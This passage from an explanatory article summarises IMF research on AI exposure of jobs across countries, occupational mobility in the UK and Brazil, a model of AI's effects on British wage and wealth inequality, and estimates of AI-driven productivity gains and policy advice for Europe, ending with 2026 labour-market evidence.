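For the wider comparison, Cazzaniga and colleagues took employment figures for 142 countries from the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labor. These figures divide jobs into only 72 groups, compared with more than 400 occupations in the 2023 paper. The authors again used the median to separate high from low exposure, and did the same for complementarity. Weighting countries by their working-age population, they arrived at these shares of employment:

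| | Exposed, high complementarity | Exposed, low complementarity | All exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 percent | 33 percent | 60 percent |
| Emerging markets | 16 percent | 24 percent | 40 percent |
| Low-income countries | 8 percent | 18 percent | 26 percent |

About 40 percent of employment worldwide is exposed to AI. The share ranges from about 46 to 78 percent across advanced economies and from about 4 to 46 percent across low-income countries.

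Cazzaniga and colleagues conclude that rich countries will feel both the disruption and the benefits first. But low-complementarity jobs make up 55 percent of exposed jobs in advanced economies and 69 percent in low-income countries. Poor countries therefore have fewer jobs that AI might replace, but fewer still that it might help. The note advises them to start with digital infrastructure and digital skills, and advises richer countries to invest in AI and improve their regulation. It recommends retraining and social safety nets for all. Pizzinelli returned to poorer countries in his March 2025 article for VoxDev, *How will AI impact jobs in emerging and developing economies?*

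An exposed job will not necessarily disappear. The note estimates that AI is more likely to help than to replace workers in nearly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies. The figures hold the mix of jobs and the tasks in each job constant, and they leave out how fast employers will adopt AI and what it will cost them.

The AIOE only ranks occupations, so the exposed share would still be 40 percent if AI became twice as good at everything. The share changes only if people move into different occupations or AI improves more at some abilities than at others.

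### Changing occupations

People whose jobs AI takes over may be able to move to jobs that it improves. In *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility*, Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2024) studied how often workers had made such moves, using labor force surveys that follow people in the United Kingdom and Brazil for five consecutive quarters. The data end in 2019, so they describe careers before generative AI. The first results appeared in the January note, and this working paper followed in June.

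Graduates' careers look similar in the two countries. Many graduates start in exposed jobs with low complementarity, such as clerical work, and move to exposed jobs with high complementarity in their 20s and 30s, usually for better pay. According to the January note, more than a third of graduates who switched out of low-complementarity jobs made this move. Young graduates could therefore gain the most from AI if it creates more high-complementarity jobs, but they could also struggle to start a career if it removes the jobs where many of them begin.

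Workers without a degree have less to gain. In Brazil they are much more likely than graduates to move from exposed, low-complementarity jobs to low-exposure jobs, which pay less. Their wages also hardly grow over their careers. Cazzaniga and colleagues calculated that if AI pushed people out of low-complementarity jobs and into unemployment, the average loss in lifetime earnings would be larger in Brazil than in the United Kingdom, because these jobs pay relatively well in Brazil. In both countries, older people who lose their jobs are less likely than younger ones to find another within a year.

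The Brazilian data may overstate how often workers change occupation. They show 34 percent of workers doing so in a single quarter, compared with 12 percent in the United Kingdom, and nearly all of the Brazilian workers who changed occupation stayed with the same employer. In the January note, the Brazilian rate for a whole year is only about 40 percent, which suggests that some of the quarterly changes are errors in recording people's occupations. The authors repeated the calculation with broader occupational groups, which should contain fewer such errors, and still found more mobility in Brazil. This supports the comparison between the countries, but not necessarily the 34 percent figure.

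Evidence from Italy is less encouraging. *An assessment of occupational exposure* (2024), a Bank of Italy paper, found that workers who change jobs mostly stay within the same type of occupation. Leaving the occupations that AI is most likely to replace may be difficult and mean lower pay, especially for people who move to less exposed work. This is closer to the pattern for Brazilians without a degree than to the one for graduates.

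### Wages, wealth and the choice to adopt AI

AI might reduce inequality by replacing well-paid office workers, or increase it by making them more productive and raising the value of what they own. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) compares these effects using a model of the British economy.

The three economists used a survey of the income and wealth of 28,588 British employees between 2016 and 2020. They counted as exposed the occupations with the highest AIOE that together made up 30 percent of hours worked. This definition is much narrower than the note's, under which almost 70 percent of British jobs are exposed. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. The automation of routine work, by contrast, mostly affected people with low incomes.

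In the model, each income group has its own wage:

wage = (1 − α) × η × Y / l

Here α is the share of the group's tasks that capital (machines and software) performs, η is the weight of the group's work in the economy, Y is total output and l is the group's labor. AI affects inequality in three ways:

- **Displacement.** AI raises α, mostly for high earners. If α rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the wage falls by 17 percent, or by about 8 percent if output also grows by 10.6 percent. Low earners, whose α changes little, gain from the higher output.
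- **Complementarity.** AI raises η for workers whom it assists. The weights have to add up to 1, so other workers' η falls. High earners tend to have high complementarity and get back some of what displacement takes from them.
- **Returns on capital.** Firms want more capital, but its supply grows only partly in response, so its owners earn more. High earners own the most wealth and hold more of it in assets such as shares.

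The data can't show how large the shock from AI will be. Rockall and colleagues assumed that it would raise capital's share of national income by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as the share rose between 1980 and 2014, the main decades of automation. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 100 if one person has everything:

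| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI without complementarity | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI with complementarity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI with complementarity and extra productivity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +12.2% | +1.6% |
| AI when firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

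Wealth inequality rises in every scenario, but the effect on wages is less certain. In an earlier version of the model, in the January 2024 note, wage inequality increased when complementarity was high, but in the 2025 paper it falls slightly even then. Whether wage inequality rises or falls therefore depends on how strongly AI complements high earners, which nobody has yet measured.

The last row of the table comes from an extended model. In the other scenarios, firms use capital for every task it can perform. In the extended model, they use it only where it is cheaper than labor. Complex tasks need more capital than simple ones but no more labor, so firms automate tasks up to a certain level of complexity, *q*\*:

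*q*\* = (labor cost / capital cost)^(1/3)

If a worker's wage doubles, *q*\* rises by 26 percent, so firms have more reason to automate the work of highly paid employees. Firms can also pay to adopt AI, which reduces the capital a task requires. Rockall and colleagues assumed that this cost would fall by 80 percent, as the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots did in Britain between 1980 and 2014. Capital's share of income then rises by 10.2 percentage points instead of 5.5, and the increase in wealth inequality nearly doubles. But the extended model leaves out complementarity, so it probably overstates the fall in wage inequality.

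The economists also tested a 15 percent tax on capital, with the revenue shared equally among households. It lowers the wealth Gini by 3.74 points and the Gini for wages plus these payments by 3.44 points, but it cuts output by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent. Since AI had raised output by 20.7 percent, the tax would leave it about 12 percent below its level before AI. The loss is this large partly because the tax covers all capital, so even firms that don't adopt AI use less capital. Rockall and colleagues present this as a trade-off for governments and leave the best policy to later research.

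All of these results assume that workers can't change occupation and never become unemployed, and that AI creates no new occupations. The mobility paper shows that many graduates do change occupation, so the model best describes a world where switching is very difficult.

### How much productivity Europe might gain

On the same day, April 4, 2025, the IMF released a second working paper by Pizzinelli, this time with three other economists. Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output that the amount of labor and capital does not explain, in 31 European countries. They used a method that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, had applied to the United States in 2024. It multiplies three numbers:

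productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost × cost saving per task

Acemoglu's values were 19.9, 23 and about 15 percent, which give a gain of about 0.7 percent. The method adds up small savings in existing work and does not cover new industries or faster scientific discovery.

Applying Acemoglu's assumptions to Europe gives a gain of close to 0.8 percent. Misch and colleagues changed two of them. They took a higher estimate of what AI can do from a study of individual tasks, and they let adoption vary with wages, because past adoption in Europe had been higher where labor was expensive. European wages are lower than American ones, so they set average adoption at 18 percent instead of 23. Their preferred estimate is a total gain of 1.1 percent over five years. It does not use the 2023 paper's measure of complementarity, because savings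 are counted the same way whether AI replaces workers or assists them.

The five-year period is an interpretation, because the formula doesn't include time. Acemoglu applied his 0.7 percent estimate to a ten-year period. Misch and colleagues describe their estimate as almost 60 percent higher than his, but per year it is about three times as high.

Richer countries gain more because higher wages make AI more worthwhile and because they have more work in exposed industries such as finance. The preferred estimate is 2 percent for Luxembourg, more than four times the figure for Romania. AI could therefore slow poorer European countries in catching up. Across 44 scenarios that combine different measures of exposure and adoption, the results vary most for rich countries. Norway's gain ranges from almost nothing to 5.1 percent.

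They also estimated how much national licensing and training rules for occupations, the EU's AI Act and data privacy laws reduce the gain. Licensing rules and the AI Act each reduce it by around 15 percent, and privacy laws reduce it by 10 percent. Together, the three reduce it by well over 30 percent, or roughly 0.4 percentage points over five years.

For these figures, the authors assumed that regulation halves exposure wherever it applies, which they chose as a midpoint between no effect and a complete block. The 10 percent for privacy laws means only that about a fifth of the gain comes from the three industries they assumed these laws would affect: information and communication, finance, and health and social work. The paper doesn't estimate the benefits of regulation, and its authors say it is not a full cost-benefit analysis.

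In early 2026, CESifo, a research network based in Munich, published a working paper with the same title, *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*. It is probably a later version of the same study.

The main objection to the 1.1 percent estimate is that it may be too low. Misch and colleagues acknowledge that if AI becomes cheap quickly, adoption in the United States could be around 80 percent instead of 23, with gains about three and a half times as large. The same increase in Europe would raise the gain to almost 4 percent. Other economists have used Acemoglu's method and found larger gains. Bergeaud's central estimate for the euro area is 2.9 percent, and Aghion and Bunel showed that different assumptions could make the American gain ten times as large. The 1.1 percent is best read as an estimate of what AI would add if it stayed fairly expensive and only improved existing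 work.

### Policy advice for Europe

The same four economists set out their recommendations in a November 2025 post on the IMF's blog, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025). They argued that Europe could gain much more in the long run, when AI may create new industries and speed up research, as it already does in drug development. They cited an estimate that AI could add 1 percent a year to US labor productivity growth, counting its contribution to new commercial knowledge. They expected a smaller but still substantial gain in Europe.

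Their first recommendation is to deepen the EU's single market, so that AI companies can easily sell in every member country. They also want to steer more savings into venture capital, since AI companies own mostly software and intellectual property. Workers should be able to move more easily to growing firms and regions, with help from portable pensions, simpler recognition of degrees and more affordable housing. Data centers need cheap and reliable electricity, which better-connected energy markets could supply. Finally, regulation should address risks to privacy and safety but remain flexible enough to change with the technology.

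The working paper supports only part of this program. It estimates the effect of only one of the five areas, regulation, and that estimate depends on the assumed halving of exposure. It also finds that wages explained past adoption of AI in Europe better than capital costs, digitalization or workers' education did. Cheaper finance may still help companies develop AI, but the paper gives little reason to expect that it would lead other firms to use more AI.

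Pizzinelli and Florian Misch presented the argument on April 14, 2026, in the IMF's *Analytical Corner* (2026), a series of short talks. In May, the IMF posted a video of the talk that runs just under 12 minutes. According to the event description, Europe may get only a modest boost to growth without reforms.

Pizzinelli's known public work on AI is about jobs, inequality and productivity. AI safety comes up in the Europe paper only as a reason for regulation that could slow adoption. This work doesn't show what he thinks about the risk of humans losing control of AI.

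### The figures in 2026

The note's estimates were still in use in October 2026, when the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, repeated on the IMF's blog that roughly 40 percent of jobs worldwide and about 60 percent in advanced economies are exposed to AI. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) linked the figures to the 2024 note. They are not a new measurement, and AI's progress since then would not necessarily have changed them.

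Georgieva also wrote that AI had so far had "no apparent impact on the job market", although she expected the nature of work to change faster. She cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific in which employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 10 percent, while demand for workers who can use AI was growing. She expects AI to add perhaps half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. That is more than twice the annual gain in the Europe paper, but her figure is for global growth rather than European productivity.

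Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Both results fit the mobility paper's concern about stepping-stone jobs. However, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November report by the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests other causes.
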